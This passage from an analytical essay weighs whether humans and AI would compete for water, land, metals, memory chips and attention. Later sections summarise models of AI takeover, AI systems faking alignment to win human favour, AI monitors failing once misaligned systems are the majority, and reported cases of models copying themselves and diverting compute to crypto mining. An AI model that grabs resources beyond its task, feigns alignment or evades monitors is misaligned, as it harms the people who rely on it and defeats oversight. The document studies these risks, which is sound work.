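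A power plant that returns nearly all its water still has to shut down if the river gets too low or too warm, so Ceres's withdrawal figure gives some indication of how exposed data centres are to drought, but very little indication of how much water they take from other users.

### Local shortages and the price of water

The national totals don't show competition for water, which is local because moving water over long distances is expensive. A data centre that needs little water over a year may still need a lot on a hot afternoon, when other users also need more. Cooley and Shimabuku report that a data centre's highest daily demand can be 3 to 30 times its average, whereas a hospital's is usually 1.5 to 2 times. A typical data centre also evaporates 74 percent of the water it takes, compared with 12 percent for public water supplies in general.

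A 100-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling generally needs the right to take 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on the day it uses the most. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, someone at the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when a developer asked for six million gallons a day.

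Two thirds of American data centres built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Cooley and Shimabuku. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) gives the same proportion for 809 planned projects. Developers choose sites mainly for cheap power, tax breaks and network connections.

The price of water gives data centre operators little reason to use less. The Desert Research Institute estimates that a dozen planned projects in Nevada could consume between 5,000 and 37,000 acre-feet a year for cooling by 2033, at a cost of $551,000 to $4.09 million, or about $110 per acre-foot. On Forethought's figures, building and running data centres of that size would cost about $22 billion a year, so water would be at most 0.02 percent of the budget.

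AI companies could therefore pay far more for water than farmers can, which is the danger that Moravec described for land and energy. But they have no reason to pay more for water than it would cost to avoid using it. A one-gigawatt data centre with evaporative cooling might consume 13,000 acre-feet a year. If dry cooling raised its electricity use by 8 percent, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost $56 million a year. Ignoring the cost of equipment, the owner would switch to dry cooling once water cost more than about $4,400 per acre-foot. An acre-foot of water grows perhaps a few hundred dollars' worth of alfalfa, so data centres can still outbid farmers. The most they would pay rises with the price of electricity, but not with the profitability of AI.

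Desalination also limits how scarce fresh water can become. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so a coastal data centre that uses 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing could make all its own cooling water with less than 1 percent of its electricity. Replacing all the irrigation water that American crops consume would take roughly 370 TWh a year, not counting the energy to pump it inland, compared with the 649 TWh that data centres may use in 2030. So a worldwide shortage of water would really be a shortage of energy, although most farmers could not afford desalinated water.

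Local water shortages are partly shortages of pipes and treatment plants. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they don't become more efficient, which is comparable to New York City's supply. Building that capacity might cost between $7 billion and $58 billion. A single gigawatt data centre costs nearly $38 billion over five years, so the industry can afford new capacity more easily than small towns can. With enough money, pipes can be built fairly quickly, but finding and developing a new source of water can take 20 years, and some river basins have none left to develop.

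Humans and their crops need water to live, while data centres use it to save electricity. Humans also have considerable power to withhold it. Public water systems supply an estimated 97 percent of the water that American data centres use on site, and state law largely governs who may take more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). A town that refuses to supply a data centre can force it to use dry cooling or go elsewhere. But the town can't stop AI from growing by withholding water alone, because machines that need no water can be installed where people could not live.

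### Land for solar farms

Data centres themselves take up little land. A gigawatt campus typically covers a few square kilometres, about as much as a large airport, so a thousand of them would cover a few thousand square kilometres. In the United States, 87 percent of existing centres are in urban areas, but more than two thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, so they increasingly occupy farmland.

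Generating their electricity could take much more land. At a sunny site, the ground receives an average of about 200 watts per square metre, counting day and night. Solar panels turn a fifth of this into electricity, and the rows need gaps between them so that they don't shade each other. After other losses, a solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of land. A gigawatt of steady power therefore needs 100 square kilometres, plus batteries for the night.

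Smith and colleagues' forecast implies that American data centres will use an average of 74 gigawatts in 2030. Solar farms could supply that from 7,400 square kilometres, an area equal to about half a percent of American cropland. The country already grows maize for fuel on more than ten times that area.

A much larger AI population would need an area that matters. Suppose AI used 20 TW, as much as the whole world economy uses today:

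20 × 10¹² W ÷ 10 W/m² = 2 × 10¹² m² = 2 million km²

The solar farms would cover an area about the size of Mexico, equal to 13 percent of the world's roughly 15 million square kilometres of cropland. Other ways of producing the power need less land.

| Source of 20 TW | Power per square metre of land | Land needed | Compared with world cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solar farms | 10 W | 2 million km² | 13% |
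| Panels covering all the ground at a sunny site | 40 W | 500,000 km² | 3% |
| Nuclear plants | 330 W | 60,000 km² | 0.4% |

None of this land has to be cropland. Deserts outside the polar regions cover about 20 million square kilometres, ten times what the ordinary solar farms would need. Bardi noted that deserts suit panels better than people. A data centre can sit beside its solar farm and send out only data. Dry cooling lets it operate without a river, though it works less well in the heat. Some people live in deserts and would lose their land, as would the plants and animals there.

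Rooftop solar panels could help too, since they take up no farmland. The world's roofs cover roughly 200,000 square kilometres, which might produce 3 TW. That is about as much electricity as the world now uses, but far less than 20 TW, and the people under those roofs would want much of it.

Nuclear power saves land but may use a lot of water. Reactors that produced 20 TW with cooling towers would evaporate around 440 cubic kilometres of water a year, about a third of what irrigation consumes worldwide. Plants on the coast could use seawater instead. The reactors would also release about 60 TW of heat, which would add only 0.12 watts per square metre of Earth.

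At 20 TW, humans and AI could therefore divide the land without much trouble, but they would have to choose to, because farmland is often cheaper to build on than remote desert. At a wholesale price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, a hectare of solar farm produces about $35,000 of electricity a year, while a hectare of wheat at the world's average yield produces about $800 of grain. Most of the $35,000 pays for panels and equipment, but a developer can usually still offer the farmer more for a good site than the wheat would earn.

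If AI kept growing, its power supply would eventually fill the deserts. At 10 watts per square metre, they could supply 200 TW, which is less than twelve doublings from what data centres use now. That growth would take about 61 years at the IEA's forecast rate, or 20 years at 50 percent a year. After that, the supply of land would be fixed for both sides. Humans have some room to adapt, and they would be harder to displace if they could live on less land. Eating less meat would free a great deal of farmland. Food made by microbes that live on hydrogen could free even more, though nobody yet produces it on a large scale.

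### Scarce ore and scarce factories

Metals and chips can be scarce because the ground contains little of the raw material, or because there are too few mines, refineries and factories to process it. The ecologists' test distinguishes these causes by whether doubling the ore in the ground tomorrow would let anyone build more machines.

Raw silicon is plentiful, making up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight. But silicon pure enough for chips, with at most about one foreign atom in a billion, is hard to get, as is the equipment to make it. Manufacturers melt the silicon in crucibles lined with exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. A flood there could delay chip production without any shortage of raw silicon.

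Gallium, which is used in power electronics and some fast chips, is more common in the crust than lead. It rarely forms ores of its own, so refiners extract it as a by-product of making aluminium, and China produces nearly all of it. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium to the United States, and suspended the ban a year later. This was interference competition between two groups of humans over a substance that neither was about to run out of. Aluminium refineries in other countries could also extract gallium if they installed the equipment.

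Copper is the most likely of these to become scarce in the ground. A common estimate is that a data centre contains about 27 tonnes of it per megawatt, not counting the power plants and lines that supply it. The 100 gigawatts that companies may build by 2030 would need 2.7 million tonnes, a little over a tenth of what the world mines in a year. Data centres drawing 20 terawatts would need 540 million tonnes, more than half of known reserves.

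Reserves are only what miners can profitably extract today. Ordinary rock also contains copper, at about a hundredth of the concentration in present ores, and the crust holds about a million times the known reserves. Extracting that copper would take far more energy per tonne. Humans and AI can also replace copper power cables with thicker aluminium ones, and aluminium is over a thousand times as abundant in the crust. As with water, enough energy would relieve much of the shortage. But electric wiring might still become too expensive for poor countries long before anyone ran out of copper.

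### Memory chips

Humans and AI already compete for DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a processor is working on. Computers, phones and AI systems all need it, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips is an advanced kind of DRAM. Three companies make almost all advanced memory, and they have moved production toward memory for AI because it is more profitable.

The price of a basic DRAM chip for laptops more than doubled in a year, although the chip had not changed. It reached $27.50 in October 2026, after nineteen record months in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). A Hong Kong shopkeeper told AFP that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory had risen from between HK$300 and HK$400 to HK$1,500, and that his business had halved since prices began to climb the previous September (*AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*,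 2026). Some customers were waiting and others were buying less powerful memory. Makers of cheaper devices have suffered most, according to *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026).

Supply has responded little across the global DRAM market. DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. Part of this increase reflects the shift to more expensive AI memory, but most of it must come from higher prices for similar products.

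For now, the supply of computer memory is nearly fixed, and the buyers with the most money get it. This is good evidence that AI companies can outbid ordinary people for something both want, without anyone intending harm. But memory doesn't limit the human population, and people can keep an old laptop for another year.

The memory shortage is also a shortage of factories. More factories would ease it, but they take years to build and equip. Cheaper sand would make no difference, because a memory module contains only a few grams of silicon. Samsung's finance chief expects shortages to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028. If advanced AI built more factories itself, humans might get cheap memory again, but a shortage of chips would no longer slow the growth of AI's demand for land and energy.

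### What recycling can supply

Metals differ from energy in that using them doesn't destroy them. The copper in an old data centre is still copper, so a population of machines that had stopped growing could build most of its replacements from its own scrap. A growing population can't, because the machines it retires come from a time when there were fewer of them. If machines last L years, their number grows by a fraction g each year, and recyclers recover a share r of the metal, then scrap can supply this share of what new machines need:

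r / (1 + g)ᴸ

Suppose machines last five years and recyclers recover 90 percent of their metal. If demand is constant, scrap supplies 90 percent of the metal needed. If demand grows 14 percent a year, scrap supplies 47 percent, and at 50 percent a year it supplies only 12 percent. The rest has to come from mines or from someone else's stock. Recycling therefore helps most once demand has levelled off, when the contest over metals is already easing.

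Some materials are also much harder to recover than copper. Gallium is spread in tiny amounts across many devices, and purifying a used chip enough to make a new one takes more effort than starting from fresh silicon. More energy and better robots might change that. Until then, metal in AI hardware is unavailable to humans while the hardware is running, even if nobody has used it up.

### Human bodies as raw material

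Yudkowsky remarked that an AI that neither loved nor hated you could still use your atoms for something else. Taken literally, this is a claim about materials. Eight billion people, averaging about 50 kilograms including children, weigh 400 million tonnes. The Earth's crust weighs about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ tonnes, 70 billion times as much.

Most of the crust is oxygen, silicon and aluminium, so a fairer comparison looks at single elements that bodies contain.

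| Element | Amount in all human bodies | Time in which the world mines that much |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | About 70 million tonnes | 5 days (as coal) |
| Phosphorus | About 4 million tonnes | 7 weeks |
| Iron | About 20,000 tonnes | 8 minutes |
| Copper | About 500 tonnes | 11 minutes |

Human bodies would be a poor source of fuel as well as of materials. Burning all of them would release about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 25 seconds. Bodies are also mostly water and spread over every continent, and people would resist, so an AI that wanted matter would do better to take almost anything else first.

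The fact that these amounts are small doesn't by itself protect anyone, for the same reason that Earth's tiny share of sunlight doesn't. But a contest over matter would endanger humans much more through the loss of the farmland, water and air they live on than through the use of their bodies, because an AI with unlimited demand would take what is easier to get first.

Their belongings are also a likelier target. Buildings, roads and machines weigh about a trillion tonnes, 2,500 times as much as the people who use them, and contain several hundred million tonnes of copper. The ore miners now dig up is less than 1 percent copper, while the wiring in buildings is nearly pure. If AI ran short of copper and nothing stopped it from taking what it needed, stripping the power grid could take less effort than opening new mines.

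## Whether AI needs human attention and support

An AI that stripped the power grid for copper would also cut off electricity to the people who keep the power stations running. As long as AI needs those people, humans are its suppliers as well as its competitors, and eliminating them would harm it. AI systems would then have reason to compete with one another for human help.

### Butler's conjecture

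In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler said he expected machines to become the superior race. But he thought they would treat people kindly, because the machines' existence was "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would feed the machines, repair them and help produce new ones, and would probably live better than in their wild state.

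Butler said his argument would hold only until the machines' "reproductive organs" developed, and he pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines. His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. The comparison with farm animals is also less comforting than it sounds, because people kept far fewer horses once engines could do their work.

### Why dependence alone does not make AI helpful

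In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine Butler's idea with a model of natural selection. They start from the problem that an AI system that helps humans may also benefit its rivals. Suppose one system spends part of its income on public health. If healthier people then support all AI systems equally, the rivals get the same support without contributing and can spend more on copying themselves. Helping humans therefore gives a system an advantage only if people favour the systems that help.

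The individuals in the model are AI instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage, such as one company's family of models. A generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate. Behaviour that leaves more copies becomes more common, whether or not any instance plans it.

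Helping people can benefit an AI lineage because its instances tend to fail together, and people then decide which ones to restore. The instances share hardware and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a single fault or shutdown can stop them all. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem. The table gives the average number of copies that one instance leaves.

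| | Normal generation | Generation with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c) | sH + A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s)H + A |

Here m is the number of copies a self-directed instance leaves in normal times. H is the number of copies added when people restore an instance, and A is the number an instance can add by restoring itself. People restore an aligned instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. When s is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind.

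A shared failure happens with probability p in each generation. Because growth compounds, a lineage that multiplies for fifty generations and then loses everything ends with nothing. Selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which is often one where some instances help humans and the rest don't. The helpers work as insurance. If accuracy is above 0.5, selection favours this aligned share:

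f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H) / (2s − 1)

No instances help if the result is negative, and all of them help if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with what an instance gives up by helping. The second term reflects the protection a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore self-directed instances by mistake or because the lineage can restore itself.

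Setting f to zero gives the minimum targeting accuracy:

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

It also gives the maximum self-restoration, as a fraction of what humans can restore:

(A/H)_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

### One case with numbers

Suppose a shared failure occurs in one generation out of 50 (p = 0.02) and helping humans takes a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.10).

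| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, relative to human capacity | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 9% |
| 95% | 14% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Even if AI can't restore itself at all, people must be at least about 86 percent accurate for any helping to survive. Once AI can restore itself about 20 percent as well as humans can, no helping survives even with perfect accuracy.

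Rewards in normal times can encourage alignment much more than rescues can. If people give the instances they judge aligned an extra B, measured as a fraction of normal output, selection favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 95 percent accuracy, a reward of about 11 percent is enough. Customers who pay for useful AI already give roughly this kind of reward, so the rescue-only case probably understates the present incentive to be useful. But customers may pay for things that don't benefit them, and their payments may do nothing for people who aren't customers.

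### How the advantage disappears

A lineage can spend resources on restoring itself instead of on helping humans. Lo and Zhao found that once a unit of resources provides more protection through self-restoration than through human favour, selection abruptly shifts to lineages that don't help at all.

Growth in the AI population can have the same effect even if technology doesn't improve. Suppose people divide a fixed capacity for restoration among all instances, and each instance can at first restore itself 1 percent as well as people can restore it. Once the population has grown a little over twentyfold, each instance gets so little human help that self-restoration passes the 20 percent limit. The population will keep growing past that point if it can survive failures on its own.

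Humans may also stop checking AI systems, because checking burdens the people who do it while everyone shares the benefit. In the model, natural selection among humans eliminates the checkers if they get no private benefit. This problem seems avoidable, since governments routinely use taxes to fund things that nobody would buy alone.

Competition for human favour can also reward deception. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping humans reduces a system's output by 10 percent, and faking help reduces it by 15 percent. People mistake one honest system in ten for a self-directed one, and they penalise systems they judge self-directed by limiting their replication. Honest systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. With a smaller penalty, systems lose more by helping than they gain by avoiding the penalty. With a larger one, honest systems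 lose so many copies through mistaken judgements that fakers outgrow them.

### Help that is too weak for humans to survive

Selection may preserve some helpful behaviour without preserving enough. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at a rate of

g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is human growth without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity, and d is the damage from self-directed activity. E is humans' exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. If exposure can rise without limit, human growth stays positive only if the aligned share is at least d/(b + d).

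If aligned activity helps humans nine times as much as an equal amount of self-directed activity harms them, humans need an aligned share of at least 10 percent. In the case above, with perfect targeting, AI reaches that share only while its self-restoration is below about 10 percent of human capacity. When self-restoration is between 10 and 20 percent, some instances still help, but the human population eventually shrinks toward zero, provided AI can outgrow humans without their support. If the benefit were only twice the harm, humans would need an aligned share of a third, which rescues alone could never produce in this case.

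Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values to see how often alignment would be sufficient. Even with AI unable to restore itself, only 2.4 percent of the combinations produced enough alignment when people offered no rewards in normal times. With a reward of 20 percent, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. It reached 99.7 percent without rewards when Lo and Zhao made failures more frequent, checking more accurate, helping less burdensome and the required share lower. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the percentages show how much the result depends on the assumed values but give little evidence of how likely it is.

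Complete dependence protects humans in a different way. If A is zero, a shrinking human population can restore fewer AI instances, so each shared failure cuts the AI population more deeply. With fewer AI instances per person, humans suffer less damage and can recover. In one simulation, the aligned share stayed at 20 percent, below the 32 percent humans needed. Humans declined, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered, and AI began to grow again.

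Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the number of humans to zero under these conditions if exposure has an upper limit. This is only weakly reassuring, because the human population could still fall very low before it recovers. In a real crash, people could also lose the skills they need to rebuild.

When AI has some ability to restore itself and humans restore more as their numbers grow, the outcome can depend on chance. Humans secured enough alignment within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point. In one of those successful runs, five shared failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for humans to secure that alignment. In another run, with only one failure, AI multiplied sooner and humans declined toward zero.

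### What the model leaves out

Natural selection works slowly in this model. In three examples where human control ended, the AI population typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to approach the behaviour that selection favoured. Companies redesign their AI systems far more often, so they could add or remove helpful behaviour long before selection among lineages had much effect.

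The model also assumes that each instance acts independently and doesn't plan ahead. If a whole lineage acts together, it can't insure itself by having only some members help, and full alignment requires even less self-restoration. A more capable system might plan ahead, behaving well because it expected a failure or trying to influence the people who decide what to restore.

The assumed failures may also be harsher than real ones. A company can keep spare copies of a model's weights and restart it from them, and will usually do so if customers pay for the model, whether or not it benefits anyone else. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The most useful part of their argument is the distinction between AI that needs people and AI that has to benefit people to get what it needs.

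### Mutual benefit under government

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) argues that mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, can last between humans and AI if institutions regulate it. Humans supply data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI supplies things such as memory, prediction and physical assistance. The model scores each human–AI pair by averaging how well each one's supply matches the other's demand.

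Mutual benefit can make a system unstable, because each side's growth feeds the other's. A simplified version with one variable for human wellbeing, x, and one for AI development, y, shows how regulation helps:

dx/dt = b − qx + wy

dy/dt = b − (q + g)y + wx

The constant b is outside support, q is how strongly each side limits itself, w is the mutual benefit and g is the restraint that government places on AI. The two sides settle at a steady level if q(q + g) is greater than w². If q is 1 and w is 1.2, they don't settle without regulation (g = 0), because q(q + g) is 1 and w² is 1.44. Setting g to 0.5 is enough, because it raises q(q + g) to 1.5.

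Chakraborty also simulated a society from 1,225 starting points, with different initial levels of AI development and government. Humans and AI coexisted in 52.5 percent of cases, AI dominated in 40.5 percent, and society got stuck in a state with little benefit in 7.0 percent. Starting with highly developed AI was the main cause of domination. In a separate comparison, an index of coexistence was 0.991 with moderate regulation, 0.320 with none, and 0.352 with too much regulation, which held back useful AI.

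These results support acting early, but they depend on government restraint, which the model simply assumes. The scoring also makes mutualism too durable. If an AI system needed nothing that humans supply, its match would be zero, but the average could still be as high as one half if humans needed the AI. In the equations, human wellbeing would then continue to boost the AI's development. Lo and Zhao's model handles this better because human help loses its value as AI learns to restore itself.

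### The most that AI would pay

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the relationship between humans and AI as a bargain over resources. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most what their cooperation adds to its output. If it could produce 95 percent as much without them, it would leave them no more than 5 percent of the resources. Competition among AI systems for human partners can raise the human share, but only up to that limit.

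This might be enough for a while, because AI could also make each resource more useful to people. In Mohseni's equations, if AI makes the resources in human hands ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. An exchange could then leave them better off until AI could produce 90 percent of its output without them. But an AI with much more bargaining power could give people just enough to keep them working, even if that left them worse off than before AI.

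AI's dependence on humans in general also doesn't protect each person. If many groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another, and the gains go to whichever group controls something that AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. Everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

The end of such a bargain has a close parallel in biology. Most complex cells rely on mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved into other cells. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do what it needed them for.

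An AI that bids for the same electricity and land as humans wants what they have, so they can't rely on its indifference. They might still keep some leverage by being able to harm it. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on humans and their threats can do it less harm. That seems likely for AI that can run its own supply chain, although new kinds of work that only humans can do would slow the change.

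### Attention as a scarce resource

Besides labour and repairs, people supply AI with an audience. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of its recipients, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes his comparison, in which abundant information makes readers' time scarce just as abundant rabbits make lettuce scarce. Simon added that readers bear most of the cost, because a newspaper takes up their time as well as their money.

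The supply of human attention is nearly fixed. Eight billion people who are awake for 16 hours a day have 128 billion waking hours a day in total, and a higher price can't produce many more. Machines, however, can produce text almost without limit. If an AI chip writes 1,000 words a second across all its users, about 21 million chips, or one for every 380 people, could write as much as everyone on Earth could read by reading for every waking hour.

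Even popular AI products would use little of people's combined waking hours. If a billion people each spent half an hour a day with chatbots, that would be 0.4 percent of the total. The effect on particular people could be much greater, since someone who talks to an AI companion for four hours a day spends a quarter of their waking life on it.

AI can also save attention. Simon thought an information system does this only if it takes in more than it gives out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An assistant that reads fifty messages and passes on three meets his test. The owner of a companion app that earns more the longer people talk to it has an incentive to take up their attention instead. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* describes how organisations steer attention through control systems and incentives. The same model could save attention or take it up,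 depending on how its owner gets paid.

Scarce attention also weakens the human checks that Lo and Zhao's model relies on. If eight million people each spent eight hours a day checking AI systems, they could give each of 10 million instances more than six hours a day. With 10 billion instances, each would get 23 seconds a day. People could use other AI systems as monitors, but this works only while most of the monitors are reliable.

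Mohseni calculates a tipping point for monitors drawn from the same population as the systems they watch. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 10 percent of their resources, and reliable monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 40 percent of those systems' resources, an average loss of 20 percent. Misaligned systems then die out if they start as less than half of the population. If they start as more than half, too few monitors are reliable and the misaligned systems take over.

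### Lost company and lost income

The time people spend with AI can deprive others of company or income. If someone talks to a chatbot instead of seeing a friend, the friend loses company too. If the chatbot replaces an hour of reading a news site, the site's writers may lose income from advertising or subscriptions.

Writers can lose income even when AI saves readers time. Suppose a reader gets what they need from a one-minute AI summary instead of spending ten minutes on the original article. The reader gains nine minutes for family or anything else, but the writer may lose a visit that would have earned them money. Machine-written articles also compete for the remaining visits. If there were four of them for every human-written one, and readers chose at random, human writers would get a fifth of the readers. Readers don't choose at random, so writers with a loyal audience would lose less.

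The remedies also differ. Payments from AI companies could replace a writer's lost income but not a friend's company. Limits on the features companion apps use to keep people talking might protect time with friends without helping writers. Attention is also harder to take by force than land because people can decline to give it, though a product that is good at holding attention can make declining harder.

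### Whether AI would still need an audience

An extra hour of human attention helps an AI system grow if it leads to something the system can use, such as a subscription or training data. It often does now, because customers' money pays for chips and electricity. But much of what AI does doesn't require people's attention. A system that designs parts for an automated mine needs orders and materials, and would gain nothing if people spent another hour a day looking at screens.

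Advanced AI could sell parts to other automated companies and use the income to build and repair its own machines. Human attention would then no longer limit its growth in general, though it would still limit companion apps and other businesses that serve people. AI systems would still have reason to compete for human attention while people owned land or decided which data centres could open, because persuading people would be a way to get those resources. That competition could end if people lost control of the resources.

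Some AI systems might want human company for its own sake, which would still give them a reason to keep people around. For the rest, Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans. The number of users would be a poor substitute, because a chatbot could have billions of users even if the factories that make its chips ran without people.

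## Whether AI demand would stop growing, and the cost of leaving humans a share

AI whose demand levelled off could run on desert sunlight and leave farmland alone, but AI whose demand kept growing would eventually fill the deserts. In the long run, whether the same resource limits both humans and AI depends more on whether AI's demand stops growing than on what AI needs. If its demand never stops growing, people will keep a share only if they can defend it or if AI is willing to leave them one.

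### An AI that makes itself content

Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, gives several reasons why he isn't very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. One is that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself satisfied with what it already had. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he calls this state a "bliss point", the economists' term for having everything one wants. An AI at its bliss point would have no use for unlimited water, energy or land. Smith suggests deliberately giving fairly smart AI this ability, so that it could turn itself into a "harmless stoner".

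Satiation in this sense is stronger than diminishing returns. Suppose an AI uses x units of energy and values the result by one of these formulas:

u(x) = min(x, 100)

v(x) = x / (x + 100)

An AI that follows u gains nothing from a 101st unit. An AI that follows v gets half of the greatest possible value from 100 units and 99 percent from 9,900, but one more unit always adds some value, so it never has a reason to stop acquiring more. Many ordinary human wants probably look more like v.

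Smith's argument is weakest on why an AI would want to rewrite its own goals. An AI would presumably judge such a change by the goals it has now. If it wants as many mathematical proofs as possible, it can predict that a contented version of itself would produce fewer, so it would consider the rewrite a mistake. Similarly, few parents would take a pill that made them happy never to see their children again. Smith's reasoning works better for an AI that cares only about its own satisfaction.

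Even an AI with a modest goal might want more resources than it seems to need. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one car red. It could still spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red, and on defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. No finite supply of resources can fully achieve absolute certainty or permanent safety. This argument depends on the AI caring about tiny improvements in probability. An AI content with 99.9 percent confidence could stop there.

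### Material use in rich countries

Smith also writes that as human societies become richer, they buy more services, their consumption of goods levels off, and they place "less and less of a burden" on natural resources.

Smith is roughly right that consumption has levelled off. By United Nations estimates, the material footprint of high-income countries has stayed fairly constant since 2000, at around 24 tonnes per person a year, although their incomes have risen. A country's material footprint counts the crops, timber, fuel, metal and minerals extracted worldwide to supply its residents. It is the best check on this claim because, unlike the tonnage used inside a country, it doesn't fall just because a factory moves abroad.

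The figures don't show material use shrinking, however. World extraction has more than tripled since 1970, from about 30 billion tonnes a year to over 100 billion. People in rich countries still use about six times as much material as people in poor ones. If all eight billion people used 24 tonnes each a year, the total would be over 190 billion. Demand can also start growing again after a long pause. American electricity use was nearly flat for about fifteen years before data centres helped to push it up.

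The comparison with AI has a larger problem, because the levelling off is per person. A single *Paramecium* also stops eating when it is full. Gause's populations ran short of bacteria because well-fed animals divided, and each half then needed food of its own. Rich countries have avoided this because their people have few children. AI systems can copy themselves, so total demand is

number of systems × demand of each system

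Even if an AI system never used more than one kilowatt, 20 billion copies of it could use 20 terawatts. AI demand would stop growing only if AI systems or their owners sought neither more copies nor more energy for each copy.

### Replacing the contented systems

Even if some AI systems did become satisfied, developers would probably build others that did not. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody, which its developer would count as a failure. Smith's harmless stoner would probably be replaced too, since a customer who paid for engineering work would not keep paying for an AI that had stopped doing it. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the companion to the book, adds that users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests, and that companies don't want it to be lazy about keeping users engaged.

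AI systems whose demand stops growing could also keep operating but end up using a minority of the energy. Suppose that 1,000 systems each use one gigawatt, and 999 of them stop growing while the last doubles its energy use every two years. After 20 years, it uses more than all the others combined, although average growth across the 1,000 systems was close to zero at the start.

This kind of selection has limits. Customers pay for useful work, and electricity and chips are expensive, so a company has reason to prefer a system that finishes a job with less. Systems that seek growth also come to dominate only if nothing blocks them. In the example, the contented systems begin with 99.9 percent of the energy, and they have an interest in stopping a rival that might one day want their share. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems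 that have seized power. If only some of them want rapid industrial expansion, it will happen anyway unless they all coordinate or the others actively fight it. A government that controlled the supply of chips or sites could also hold back the system that sought the most resources.

Developers could try to train restraint directly. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the companion, describes how a large international project might do this with practice problems that penalise an AI for using more effort than a task needs. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this restraint would be a "surface patch" that would not survive as the AI became more capable and modified itself. They think a mind that pushes toward a goal has a simpler structure than one that pushes just hard enough and never builds anything that pushes harder. They may be right, but this is a judgement about minds nobody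 has built. The many limited and conflicting wants of human beings also suggest that training can produce less simple designs.

### What present models show about demand

Researchers have begun to look for cases where current models acquire resources without being asked. In tests published by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, a model told to make money sometimes also tried to copy itself. Around the start of 2026, an Alibaba team reported that an agent in training had diverted some of its computing power to mining cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks required this.

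Both cases are evidence that a model can seek resources not mentioned in its instructions, but they don't show how much it would take. An agent that takes extra processors to score better on one exercise might have no use for them afterwards, but in an hour-long test it would look the same as an agent that would keep taking more forever.

Restraint in a test is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky observes that people who seem to lack large ambitions have usually never been credibly offered the universe, so their lack of interest proves little. Similarly, a model that stays within its task may have no use for more resources, or it may have had no realistic chance of getting them. Studies of current models can therefore identify training methods that make resource grabbing more or less common, but they can't establish where a far more capable system's demand would level off.

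*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes acting on the wants that models already seem to have. Some unintended wants are easy to satisfy. For example, if a model mainly wants a high score from whatever grades its work, developers can give it one, provided they haven't caught it undermining their control. They don't have to use that score to change the model that customers use.

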